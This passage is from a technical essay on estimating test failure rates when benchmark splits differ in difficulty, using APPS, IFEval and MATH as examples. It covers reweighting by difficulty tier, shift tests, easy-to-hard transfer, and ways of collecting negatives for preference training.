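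A panel of unrelated models can therefore show that a split is harder for models in general but give a wrong estimate of how hard it is for the developer's own model after training. It helps to include the developer's base model and, if possible, another team's fine-tuned version of it that hasn't trained on either split. In Duan's study, one such version predicted more accurately than any measure from the base model alone which problems a new training run would improve.

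### Telling the splits apart by their text

A classifier two-sample test needs no model responses. The developer trains a classifier to guess which split a prompt came from, and checks whether it does better than chance on prompts it hasn't seen. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, credit the idea to a 2003 paper by Friedman and set out the procedure in five steps:

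1. Take equal numbers of prompts from the two splits, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the others to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the prompts set aside.
5. Calculate how likely such an accuracy would be if the two splits came from the same source.

If both splits came from the same distribution, the classifier could only guess which split a prompt came from. Its accuracy on $n$ held-out prompts would roughly follow a normal distribution with mean ½ and variance $1/(4n)$. For 1,000 prompts, an accuracy above 52.6% would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

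Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the approximate chance of detecting a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$ and the test allows false alarms at a rate $\alpha$, the chance is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{\tfrac14 - \epsilon^2}}\right)$$

If the classifier's true accuracy is 52%, a test on 1,000 prompts would detect the difference 35% of the time, and a test on 5,000 would detect it 88% of the time. Setting aside more prompts for the test leaves fewer for training the classifier, which may lower its accuracy.

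Friedman's version uses the data more fully, according to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022). The classifier trains on all the examples and scores each one, and an ordinary statistical test compares the scores of the two groups. Because the classifier scores the same examples it trained on, we should expect the groups' scores to differ somewhat even if both groups come from the same source. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels shows how large a difference to expect in that case.

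#### Why a successful classifier doesn't prove a harder split

A classifier can use any difference in the text, including differences unrelated to difficulty. This problem arose in research on membership inference, the task of telling from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. To test these methods, researchers needed texts that a model had trained on and texts that it hadn't, and they often collected the second group from a later period.

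*SoK* (2024) describes a classifier that could tell the two groups apart from word counts alone, without using the language model. The most useful words were mainly years, and the wording of transcription notices in e-books had also changed over time. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found large differences with a similar classifier, trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the other 20%. *FiMMIA* (2025) used simple classifiers with five-fold cross-validation to check text and image membership inference benchmarks, and found severe shifts in most of them.

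The APPS splits probably differ in similar ways, since they draw on different mixes of websites and each site has its own style. A classifier that recognised Kattis formatting might tell the splits apart well without detecting anything about difficulty. The developer can look at the words the classifier relies on, remove obvious giveaways such as site names and dates, and run the test again.

Even a real change in content may be harmless. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran several shift tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found that its original training and test splits differ. Many of the digits that a classifier most confidently assigned to the test split were sixes. On average, the training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. They checked whether the shift was harmful and found no cause for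 concern. In another experiment, the two sets showed the same objects from opposite sides. The tests detected the difference, but it did not reduce the object-recognition model's accuracy.

To check whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues take the examples that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new source, label them correctly and measure the model's accuracy on them. If the model does badly, the shift is probably harmful. This needs far fewer labels than testing on everything, but those examples are the least typical of the old source, so the model's failure rate on them isn't a reliable estimate of its rate on the whole test split.

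The developer can also rank the prompts in a validation slice by the classifier's score for how closely they resemble test prompts. If the model fails more often on the highest-scoring prompts, whatever distinguishes the splits is probably related to difficulty.

Measures of the distance between two sets of texts have the same limitation. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied prompts that people had sent to OpenAI models. They used MAUVE, a text similarity score, to compare prompts from different months, user groups and places. Two random samples of their data scored 0.96. For each comparison, they fine-tuned an "oracle" model on prompts from the same source as the evaluation prompts and another model on prompts from a different source. GPT-4o judged which model gave better answers.

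| What differs | Text similarity (MAUVE) | Share of comparisons the oracle won |
|---|---|---|
| Time period | 0.54 | 44% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% |

Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, but the oracle won twice as often in the user-group comparisons. This may be partly because the oracle in the time comparisons also trained on the earlier months, which made the two models' training data much more similar. The oracle's wins also reflect the benefit of training on matching data, which isn't the same as difficulty. Still, a developer who looked only at the similarity scores would have expected the oracle to win more often in the time comparisons.

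#### Why an unsuccessful classifier doesn't prove equal difficulty

The classifier may have had too little data. Rabanser and colleagues introduced artificial shifts into two image datasets. The classifier test detected 21% of the shifts with 100 samples from the shifted source, 51% with 1,000 and 67% with 10,000. A test based on the output probabilities of the model that did the actual task detected 47% with 100 samples.

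A larger sample doesn't always help, because a small change in text can change the difficulty a lot. Adding one condition to a maths problem may barely change its vocabulary but lengthen the solution from two steps to ten. The best model's failure rate nearly tripled on Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 images, although a classifier could hardly distinguish them from the old ones. A classifier that reads only the prompts also can't detect differences in grading, such as the larger number of test cases per problem in the APPS test split.

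*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that testing only for the presence of a shift isn't practical, because it doesn't take harm into account. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) defines a shift as harmful if two or more models that do well on the original source disagree more often on the new one.

Measuring how often two models disagree doesn't require reference answers, which is useful when the test answers are hidden. If each question has one correct answer, at least one model is wrong whenever two disagree. Two models that disagree on 20% of prompts must therefore have an average failure rate of at least 10%. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee a low failure rate, since models can agree on a wrong answer. Comparing the splits also requires new prompts from the training source, because models that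 have memorised the same training answers will agree on the original prompts.

### Test sets made from one model's failures

Some test sets are harder because their creators kept only the questions that a particular model got wrong. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) made one such set, IFEval-Hard, from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. They ran GPT-4o 20 times on every prompt and kept the 148 on which it failed at least once.

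| Model | Accuracy, IFEval | Accuracy, IFEval-Hard | Drop | Increase in log-odds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 39.9% | 41.4 points | 1.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.2% | 58.1% | 29.1 points | 1.59 |
| GPT-5 | 93.5% | 82.4% | 11.1 points | 1.12 |

The last column shows the change in log-odds, calculated from the published accuracies, which is a fairer comparison than the drop in points. GPT-5's drop in points is about a quarter of GPT-4o's, but its change in log-odds is more than half as large. Much of the difference in points arises because GPT-5 starts with a low failure rate. The rest is consistent with a selection effect. Some of the 148 prompts are hard for models in general, while others were hard only for GPT-4o or were ones it failed by chance.

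An invented example separates these causes. Suppose model A answers 1,000 prompts once each and fails on 100, which become the "hard" set. Model B also fails on 10% of all the prompts. The failure rates on the hard set depend on why model A failed:

| Why model A failed | Model A, same run | Model A, new run | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck: every prompt has a 10% risk | 100% | 10% | 10% |
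| A weakness that only model A has | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Difficulty that both models share | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The set is harder for both models only in the last case. Rerunning model A removes the effect of luck, but finding out whether the difficulty is shared requires testing another model. Real sets are mixtures of these cases, and IFEval-Hard clearly contains some shared difficulty. The published accuracies imply that GPT-5 failed on about 26 of the 148 IFEval-Hard prompts (18%) and about 9 of the other 393 (2%).

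Requiring only one failure in 20 runs also lets in prompts that GPT-4o nearly always gets right. A prompt with a 1% failure risk has an 18% chance of selection, and one with a 5% risk has a 64% chance. Using fewer runs would exclude more of these prompts but make the selection noisier. Duan cites Chakma and colleagues, who found that difficulty labels based on a few samples were unstable.

A developer who evaluates on such a set should therefore check which model its creators used to select the prompts. If they used the developer's own model or a closely related one, the test failure rate will overstate how much harder the set is for other models. Mined negatives are also selected because the model failed on them, so it will fail on them less often in the next run, even without any training in between.

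### Which test to run first

The tests below are in rough order of cost, and each can influence how the developer runs the next.

| Test | What it needs | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare tiers, sources and graders | The benchmark's documentation | Different mixtures of labelled difficulty, or stricter grading | Difficulty that people don't notice |
| Train a text classifier | The prompts from both splits | Differences in wording, topic or format | Harder prompts with similar wording, and stricter grading |
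| Run a checkpoint from before fine-tuning | A few hundred prompts per split, with answers | A gap for the developer's own model | Contamination, and differences that appear only after training |
| Run a reference panel | The same prompts, and several untrained-on models | A shift that many models share | Difficulty specific to the developer's model |
| Have people solve both sets | Paid solvers and time | A difference in difficulty for people | Difficulty specific to models |

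For APPS, the documentation gives good reason to expect a difference between the splits, so the developer could skip the classifier and run models on both. If the earlier checkpoint and four panel models each answered 300 problems from each split once, they would produce 3,000 programs. Drawing at least 50 problems from each tier would show whether the models fail more often on competition problems than on introductory ones, but the developer would then need to weight the tiers by their real shares when comparing the splits. Both samples need the same number of test cases per problem.

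If the classifier finds nothing on another benchmark, the earlier checkpoint is still worth running, since this takes the fewest resources of any test that measures failures directly. The panel is most useful when that checkpoint shows a gap that could come from leaked prompts. A similar change in log-odds across models with different training data would suggest a difference in difficulty, while a gap in only one or two models would suggest contamination. Human solvers are seldom worth the expense for this purpose. The GSM1k study had too few of them to rule out a modest difference, and people's results may not apply to models.

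## Estimating the test failure rate from training failures

A developer can predict the test failure rate from failures on training-type prompts, even when the test split contains more hard prompts than the training split. To do this, the developer weights the model's failure rate in each difficulty tier by that tier's share of the test split. Benchmark papers often publish these shares, so the developer may not need any test answers.

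### Reweighting the difficulty tiers

A split's failure rate is the average of the failure rates in its tiers, weighted by the size of each tier. Let $w_t$ be the share of test prompts in tier $t$, and $f_t$ the model's failure rate on prompts of that tier that come from the training split but that the model hasn't trained on. Reweighting predicts

$$\hat F_{\text{test}} = \sum_t w_t f_t$$

The formula assumes that prompts in the same tier are equally hard for the model in both splits. HotpotQA's creators assigned its hard questions to splits at random, so those questions should meet this assumption. The assumption may fail for APPS, because its problems were not assigned at random within tiers.

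In the running APPS example, the problem counts are real and every failure rate is invented. Suppose the fine-tuned model has these failure rates on problems it hasn't trained on:

| Tier | Failure rate (invented) | Share of training split | Share of test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 2% | 52.8% | 20% |
| Interview | 10% | 40.0% | 60% |
| Competition | 40% | 7.2% | 20% |
| **Weighted average** | | **7.9%** | **14.4%** |

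With the training shares, the average is 7.9%, the same as the rate on the validation slice. With the test shares, it is

$$0.2 \times 2\% + 0.6 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 14.4\%$$

The model is no worse at any kind of problem, but its failure rate rises by 6.5 points. The larger share of competition problems alone adds 5.1 points.

The failure rate for each tier has to come from prompts the model did not train on. Suppose the model fails on 1%, 4% and 12% of responses to the problems it trained on, which gives the overall training failure rate of 3.0%. Reweighting those rates to match the test set's mix of tiers predicts a test failure rate of only 5.0%. This is too low because the model fails less often on problems it trained on than on new problems in the same tier.

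Real models also perform very differently across the tiers. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, reports that GPT-4 with a code-generation method called CodeChain solved 71.1% of introductory, 55.0% of interview and 23.3% of competition problems. At those rates, it would fail on 38.8% of the training mix and 48.1% of the test mix.

The survey reports an overall accuracy of 61.5% for the same system, but the tier results average to 51.9% when weighted by the official test mix. The overall figure probably comes from a different selection of problems. For WizardCoder, an open model, the weighted tier results do match the published 10.5%. A developer who uses published tier rates should first check them against the overall figure in this way.

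### What the tiers leave unexplained

The test failure rate in the example is 18.0%, so the prediction of 14.4% is 3.6 points too low. If $v_t$ is a tier's share of the training split and $g_t$ the model's failure rate on that tier's test prompts, the shift divides into

$$F_{\text{test}} - F_{\text{slice}} = \underbrace{\sum_t (w_t - v_t) f_t}_{\text{mix of tiers: 6.5 points}} + \underbrace{\sum_t w_t (g_t - f_t)}_{\text{within tiers: 3.6 points}}$$

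The 3.6 points could have several causes:

- **Grading.** Test problems have more test cases than training problems. If regrading the test responses on fewer cases lowered the failure rate to 16.0%, stricter grading would explain 2.0 of the 3.6 points.
- **Broad tiers.** Hendrycks and colleagues merged several websites' difficulty scales into three tiers, so a competition problem from one site may be much harder than one from another, and the mix of sites probably differs between the splits.
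- **Format.** Some APPS problems supply starter code and ask for a function, while others ask for a whole program that reads input and prints output. A model may fail more often on one format, and the splits may contain different shares of each.
- **Leaked solutions.** If the model saw more of the training problems than the test problems in pretraining, its failure rate on the slice is too low.
- **Chance.** The slice may contain unusually easy problems.

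These causes can also offset one another. Wrong programs pass more easily on the test problems with only two test cases, which lowers the test failure rate and could hide extra difficulty elsewhere.

Dividing the tiers further by website or format would remove some of the differences within them, but it would also leave fewer problems in each group, and the hardest tier already has very few.

### How few hard problems limit the estimate

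A random tenth of the APPS training split contains about 36 competition problems. If the model fails on 40% of responses to them, the standard error is at most

$$\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/36} \approx 8.2 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% margin is 16 points either way. Competition problems make up a fifth of the test split, so they alone add 3.2 points of uncertainty to the predicted test rate.

Cross-fitting would let the developer use every training problem, but it requires multiple training runs. With ten folds, the developer trains ten models on 4,500 problems each and runs each model on the remaining 500, so every competition problem gets responses from a model that wasn't trained on it.

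| Tier | Problems in slice | Margin on predicted test rate | Problems with cross-fitting | Margin on predicted test rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 264 | ±0.3 points | 2,639 | ±0.1 points |
| Interview | 200 | ±2.5 points | 2,000 | ±0.8 points |
| Competition | 36 | ±3.2 points | 361 | ±1.0 points |
| **All tiers** | **500** | **±4.1 points** | **5,000** | **±1.3 points** |

The margins are again for the worst case, in which all responses to a problem agree. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squared margins.

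With the slice alone, the predicted test failure rate ranges from 10.3% to 18.5%. This includes the observed 18.0%, so the unexplained gap of 3.6 points could be chance. With cross-fitting, the gap is 3.6 ± 1.7 points after accounting for the test rate's own margin of about 1.1 points, and the developer would have good reason to look for a cause.

Holding back more of the problems that matter most to the estimate reduces the margin without extra training runs. For a slice of 500, the margin falls from 4.1 points to a minimum of 2.7 with roughly 46 introductory, 294 interview and 160 competition problems, chosen at random within each tier. However, this removes almost half of the competition problems from training, which may make the model worse at them. The slice also no longer has the same mix as the training split, so the developer has to reweight it to the training shares before calculating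 the optimism.

Reweighting fails if the test split has a tier that the training split lacks. If the APPS training split had no competition problems, the other tiers would contribute 6.4 points to the predicted test failure rate and competition problems could add anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so the prediction would range from 6.4% to 26.4%.

Extending the pattern from the two easier tiers doesn't help much, because they don't show how fast the failure rate rises with difficulty. It goes from 2% on introductory problems to 10% on interview problems. If it rises by the same 8 points again, it will be 18% on competition problems, for a test rate of 10.0%. If it rises fivefold again, it will be 50%, for a test rate of 16.4%. The developer needs some competition problems with answers from another source, and 100 of them would reduce that tier's contribution to the test rate's margin of error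 to about 2 points.

### Training on one level and testing on another

Extrapolating between tiers would be safer if models that learned to solve easy problems also reliably improved on hard ones. Two papers from 2024 appear to disagree about how much they improve.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models either easy or hard examples and tested them on hard questions. They measured the share of the possible improvement that easy examples achieved:

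$$\text{Supervision Gap Recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

The three terms are a model's accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, after hard examples, and with no examples. For Llama 2 70B, the result was usually between 70% and 100%.

Easy examples can recover most of the gap between using no examples and using hard ones, yet still leave a high failure rate on hard questions. Suppose a model fails on 50% of hard questions without examples, 40% after hard examples and 42% after easy ones. The easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap. Hase and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the test questions got harder.

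Their main results also used very little training data, with eight or ten examples in the prompt, or 160 when they updated the model's weights or trained a classifier on its internal states. Easy examples also helped less the further they were below the test questions in difficulty. On college-level science and maths questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

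Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, were less optimistic about training on easy problems. They fine-tuned Llemma, an open maths model, on problems from MATH. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 32.2% of a test set covering all five levels when trained on levels 1 to 3, and 35.4% when trained on all five. Their main claim is that reward models trained on easy problems are better at judging solutions to hard problems than the generating models are at solving them.

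The two papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The same Llemma model solved 20.6% of the problems with only examples in its prompt. Using that as the baseline, training on easy levels recovered 78% of the gap, which is within Hase and colleagues' range. The comparison is rough because Sun and colleagues' figures cover easy problems as well as hard ones.

For a developer who counts failures, the rates by level are more useful. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models had these failure rates, depending on the source of their fine-tuning solutions:

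| Training | Failure rate, levels 1–3 | Failure rate, levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on all levels (ChatGPT solutions) | 48.3% | 86.3% |
| SFT on levels 1–3 (ChatGPT solutions) | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| The same, then DPO on levels 1–3 | 46.2% | 84.0% |
| SFT on levels 1–3 (GPT-4 solutions) | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| The same, then DPO on levels 1–3 | 58.0% | 87.8% |

DPO on easy problems lowered the failure rate by 10 to 14 points on easy problems but by at most about 1 point on hard ones. A developer who measured only the easy problems would have expected far more progress on a hard test set. Adding the hard levels to SFT didn't reduce failures on them either, though the 1.2-point difference is only about three problems.

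Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned Code Llama, an open coding model, on APPS. After training only on introductory problems, the 34-billion-parameter version failed on 79% of introductory, 94% of interview and 99% of competition problems. After training on all tiers, it failed on 78%, 95% and 98%. Each tier's failure rate was nearly the same with either training set, but a model that fails on nearly every hard problem can't show much of an effect.

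Kordi and colleagues found stronger limits on how well training transfers between difficulty levels. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks by IRT difficulty and divided each benchmark into ten equal bins. They then fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Accuracy improved most in bins close to the training bin. The gains shrank in more distant bins, where some models did worse than before fine-tuning.

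The effect of training on easy or hard questions varied by benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the easiest bin of questions did well on neighbouring bins but much worse from the middle of the difficulty range upward. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the same model worse at easy ones. On ARC, training on any bin barely changed the model's performance.

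Kordi and colleagues offer three reasons why their findings differ from those of the 2024 papers. Some questions that people call easy are hard for models, so the earlier "easy" training sets mixed easy and hard questions. Ten bins also allow a wider gap between training and test difficulty than two or three do. And their six benchmarks cover a range of skills, so the results depend less on any one dataset. But most of their bins were small, with about 130 questions each for GSM8K and MATH, so a poor fine-tuning run could explain some of the losses.

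These results don't rule out reweighting, which uses a separate failure rate for each tier, measured on the fine-tuned model. But if the developer later adds competition problems to the training data, the model's failure rates may change in every tier, and the old ones no longer apply.

Fine-tuning could also create a difference within a broad tier. Suppose the competition problems in the training split are mostly near the bottom of the tier and those in the test split are mostly near the top. Fine-tuning would then help more on the slice than on the test split. A checkpoint from before fine-tuning would show only part of that difference.

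#### A direct check on MATH

Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on one difficulty level of MATH at a time. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assign the levels according to the kind of reasoning required, from applying a basic rule (level 1) to reasoning from axioms (level 5). On a test set with equal numbers of problems at each level, the failure rates on level-5 problems were:

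| Model | Before training | Trained on level 1 | Trained on level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 77.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 47.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on hard problems also helps with easy ones, while training on easy problems helps much less with hard ones. The 3B results fit that conclusion, but the 7B results provide little evidence either way. The 7B scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 problems per level, so the two trained versions would differ by only one problem. Chen and colleagues also chose each model's checkpoint by its score on the same test set.

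Before training, both models were also tested on problems from the training set. This directly checks the assumption behind reweighting, that problems at the same level are equally hard in both sets. If they are, a model that has trained on neither set should fail equally often on both at each level. In nine of the ten comparisons, the two failure rates were within 8 percentage points of each other.

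The exception was the 3B model at level 5, the hardest level, where it failed on 56.5% of the training problems and 77.5% of the test problems. Chance would seldom produce so large a difference in a single comparison, but it is less surprising as the largest difference in ten comparisons. The 7B model's rates at that level were 48% and 50%, so the test problems probably weren't much harder in general. Still, reweighting would have underestimated the 3B model's failure rate at level 5 by 21 percentage points, an error that would matter most on a test set with many level 5 problems.

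### Predictions from other models' results

A developer without difficulty labels can instead look at how other models' failure rates change between the two sources. Recht and colleagues' image classifiers fell close to a line when plotted by accuracy on the old and new test sets. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, investigated how common such lines are. They trained over 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on held-out images from its training source with its accuracy on images from elsewhere. On the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, many of the results followed

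$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{test}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) + b$$

A fixed shift in difficulty corresponds to $a = 1$ and a negative $b$. The lines accounted for at least 99% of the variation on rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 98% on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

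Other shifts did not follow this pattern. On tissue images from a hospital that wasn't in the training data, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different linear trend from models trained from scratch.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can even reverse. When noisy training data is combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features, models that are more accurate on data from the training source can be less accurate on other data. In that case, choosing the checkpoint with the fewest failures on a validation slice would increase failures on the test split.

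#### Why one training score isn't enough

A line fitted across many models can't convert one model's training failure rate into a test failure rate. Miller and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out images, but a training failure rate also depends on what the model has memorized. In the invented APPS example, a line with $a = 1$ and $b = -0.50$ correctly converts the slice's 7.9% failure rate into a test failure rate of about 18%. It converts the 3.0% training failure rate into 8.4%, less than half the true rate.

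The developer also has to know the line, and a single model gives only one point, which is not enough to determine $a$ and $b$. Finding them requires several models with known results on both sources, so the developer needs either the test answers or published scores.

Even a well-established line may not apply to the developer's model. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B had similar failure rates on GSM8K, but on GSM1k one model's rate rose and the other's fell. Language models are pretrained on different data, so two models with the same score on one benchmark can have very different scores on another.

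#### Agreement between models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when the accuracies of neural networks follow a line, the rates at which pairs of networks give the same answer tend to follow a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires only the prompts, so the accuracy line can be estimated without test answers.

A developer would run several models on the slice and the test prompts, and calculate how often each pair of models agrees on each set. Suppose one pair agrees on 92% of the slice and 82% of the test prompts, and another on 84% and 70% (these rates are also invented). On the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.95 and an intercept of −0.42. For the fine-tuned model, which has 92.1% accuracy on the slice, the line predicts a test failure rate of 17.8%. In practice, the developer would use many pairs and check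 that their points fall on a line.

The method has the same weaknesses as accuracy lines. It can also mislead if the models share errors, as several versions of one base model may, because their agreement can stay high while their accuracy falls. For code, the developer has to check agreement by running the programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs, since two correct programs rarely have identical text.

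*Agreement-on-the-Line* also discusses earlier work on networks that differ only in their random starting point. The rate at which two such networks disagree on new examples from the training source closely matches their failure rate, provided their combined confidence is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The disagreement rate could therefore help estimate the failure rate on new training-type prompts without known answers.

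#### Confidence thresholds

The developer can also estimate the test failure rate from a single model's confidence. The developer gives each response a confidence score, such as the average probability of its tokens, and chooses a threshold so that the share of slice responses below it equals the failure rate on the slice. The predicted test failure rate is the share of test responses below the same threshold.

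In the APPS example, 158 of the 2,000 slice responses failed, so the developer would set the threshold just above the 158 lowest scores. If 2,900 of the 20,000 test responses fell below it, the predicted failure rate would be 14.5%, which is 3.5 points too low. The prediction would be too low if the model were so overconfident on harder problems that it gave some wrong programs the same scores as correct ones in the slice.

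The threshold has to be set on prompts the model was not trained on. A model usually assigns very high probability to answers it has memorised, so a threshold set on its training prompts would be too high for new ones, or would be based on only a few failures. Preference training changes the model's probabilities directly, so the developer should also set the threshold again after each round.

Reweighting, agreement and confidence all rely on an assumption that the developer can check only with answered test-type prompts. If the developer can obtain 400 such prompts from outside the test split, the failure rate on them has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points when the true rate is 18%. This estimate is about as precise as one from reweighting a random slice of 500, and it doesn't require prompts in the same tier to be equally hard.

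## Choosing negatives once the difference is known

The choice of negatives depends on whether optimism or a shift causes more of the gap between training and test failure rates.

| Main cause of the gap | Where to get negatives |
|---|---|
| Neither is large | The fine-tuned model's failures on its training prompts |
| Optimism | Failures of similar models that have not learned the prompts |
| Difficulty shift | Harder prompts, more samples from the hard tiers, or constructed errors |
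| Both | Failures on unlearned prompts, with a larger share from the hard tiers |

The failure rates in the APPS example are all invented. In that example, 4.9 points of the gap come from optimism and 10.1 from the shift, so the last row applies. Any part of the shift that comes from stricter grading needs a different remedy, such as more test cases for the training problems.

### When the model has learned its training prompts

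A fine-tuned model's own failures are on-policy, but on its training prompts they show only how it behaves after it has learned the answers. A similar model that hasn't trained on a prompt is a better guide to how the fine-tuned model would behave if that prompt were new. A developer can get such a model by cross-fitting, saving an early checkpoint or fine-tuning only briefly.

For cross-fitting, the developer fine-tunes one copy of the base model for each fold, as when estimating failure rates, but also keeps the failures. The developer then fine-tunes the final model on every prompt and runs DPO with the failures from all the folds. Prompts that share a source should stay in the same fold.

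With $k$ folds, each copy trains on $(k-1)/k$ of the data, so training all the copies takes as much compute as $k-1$ full training runs. That is nine extra runs with ten folds, or one extra run with two folds. Sampling takes no more compute than usual, because only one copy answers each prompt.

Rasooli and Parthasarathy (2018), in *Entity-Aware Language Model as an Unsupervised Reranker*, used ten folds for a related purpose. Their reranker chose among several candidate transcriptions of music requests produced by a speech recogniser. They had no transcribed speech to train it on, so they made wrong candidates by swapping words in ordinary text for similar-sounding ones. For each sentence, they made 30 variants and kept the five that a simple language model rated most probable.

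For each sentence, a copy of the language model that hadn't trained on it rated the sentence and its variants. The reranker also used these ratings as an input. If the language model had already seen the correct sentences, it would have rated them too highly, and the reranker would have learned to rely too much on the ratings. Combined with a stronger language model, the reranker cut the word error rate on the test set to 11.12%, compared with 11.56% for the stronger model alone. Rasooli and Parthasarathy did not test a version without cross-fitting, so its contribution is unknown. Their cross-fitted model selected negatives but didn't write them.

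Cross-fitted negatives are slightly off-policy. With ten folds, each copy shares the final model's base, training method and 90% of its data, but the final model has also trained on the prompts held out from that copy and may answer most of them correctly. DPO initially gives every pair the same weight, including pairs that correct errors the final model no longer makes on those prompts. Such pairs help only if the correction carries over to new prompts.

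Splitting the data once avoids this problem and needs no extra training runs. The developer fine-tunes on half of the prompts, collects failures on the other half, and runs DPO on the same model. The negatives are on-policy and come from prompts the model hasn't trained on, but SFT gets only half the data. In the APPS example, one response to each of 2,500 held-out problems would give about 199 failures, or more if the smaller training set made the model worse.

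#### Early checkpoints

Early in fine-tuning, a model fails about as often on its training prompts as on new ones, because it hasn't yet memorized particular answers. In *Dynamic Hybrid Relation Network for Cross-Domain Context-Dependent Semantic Parsing* (2021), Hui, Geng and colleagues collected negatives at that stage. Their system converts the questions in a conversation into SQL, and a reranker chooses among its candidate queries. They trained the system until it did about equally well on the training and validation sets, then used its incorrect queries for the training questions as negatives for the reranker.

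The reranker raised accuracy on individual questions from 52.0% to 54.1% on SParC and from 42.6% to 45.7% on CoSQL, two benchmarks of such conversations. Hui and colleagues report that this timing helped them get the best reranking results, but they give no figures for other timings.

Using an early checkpoint takes almost no extra work if the developer already saves checkpoints, but it also makes errors that further training would have removed. Suppose, again with invented rates, that an early checkpoint fails on 15% of both trained and held-back APPS problems, while the final model fails on 7.9% of new ones. Then at most 53% of the early checkpoint's failures can be ones the final model would also make on new problems. Pairs built from the other failures would correct errors that SFT corrects anyway.

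The validation slice has to come from the same source as the training prompts. If a developer chose the checkpoint whose failure rate on training prompts matched the 18.0% failure rate on the APPS test split, it would be too early a checkpoint. That checkpoint would fail more often because it was less capable, and its failures would still come mainly from introductory and interview problems.

#### Short fine-tuning

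Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They stopped fine-tuning after two passes over the training problems because they needed both right and wrong solutions to train a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct. They sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, labelled each by its final answer, and trained the verifier on them for one pass.

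Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model for up to 100 passes over the training data and chose to use two. The model's single-attempt accuracy on test problems kept rising for most of the 100 passes, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. They attribute this to overconfidence. As the model sees the same data repeatedly, its attempts become more alike and cover fewer of the possible solutions. A developer who samples responses from the model at that stage gets many copies of a few answers, and fewer prompts with both right and wrong responses.

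The same two-pass model wrote both the verifier's negatives and the solutions that the verifier ranked at test time, so the negatives were on-policy in the sense that mattered. A developer can do the equivalent by starting DPO from the briefly trained model, but the model then misses whatever further SFT would have added. That can be a lot, since Kopiczko and colleagues' model gained 12 to 26 points from training 128 times on the same small set of solutions.

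| Method | Extra training | Closeness to on-policy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-fitting, ten folds | About nine SFT runs | Close | The final model has learned the prompts |
| Half for SFT, half for mining | None | On-policy in the first round | SFT has half as much data |
| Early checkpoint | None | Less close the longer SFT continues | Includes errors that SFT would remove |
| Short fine-tuning | None | On-policy if DPO starts from the same model | Lower accuracy at the start of DPO |

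It is unclear how much closeness matters. Most of ExCoT's improvement on BIRD came from GPT-4o's solutions, and the on-policy rounds added about two points. *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* used preference pairs that contained written reasoning followed by a label. These pairs raised macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the two classes, from 0.771 to 0.789 for a classifier that had learned to write such reasoning, but lowered it from 0.781 to 0.699 for one trained to give only labels. A developer can look for this kind of mismatch between the pairs and the model before DPO by comparing the average log-probability per token of the negatives with that of the model's own responses.

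### When the test prompts are harder

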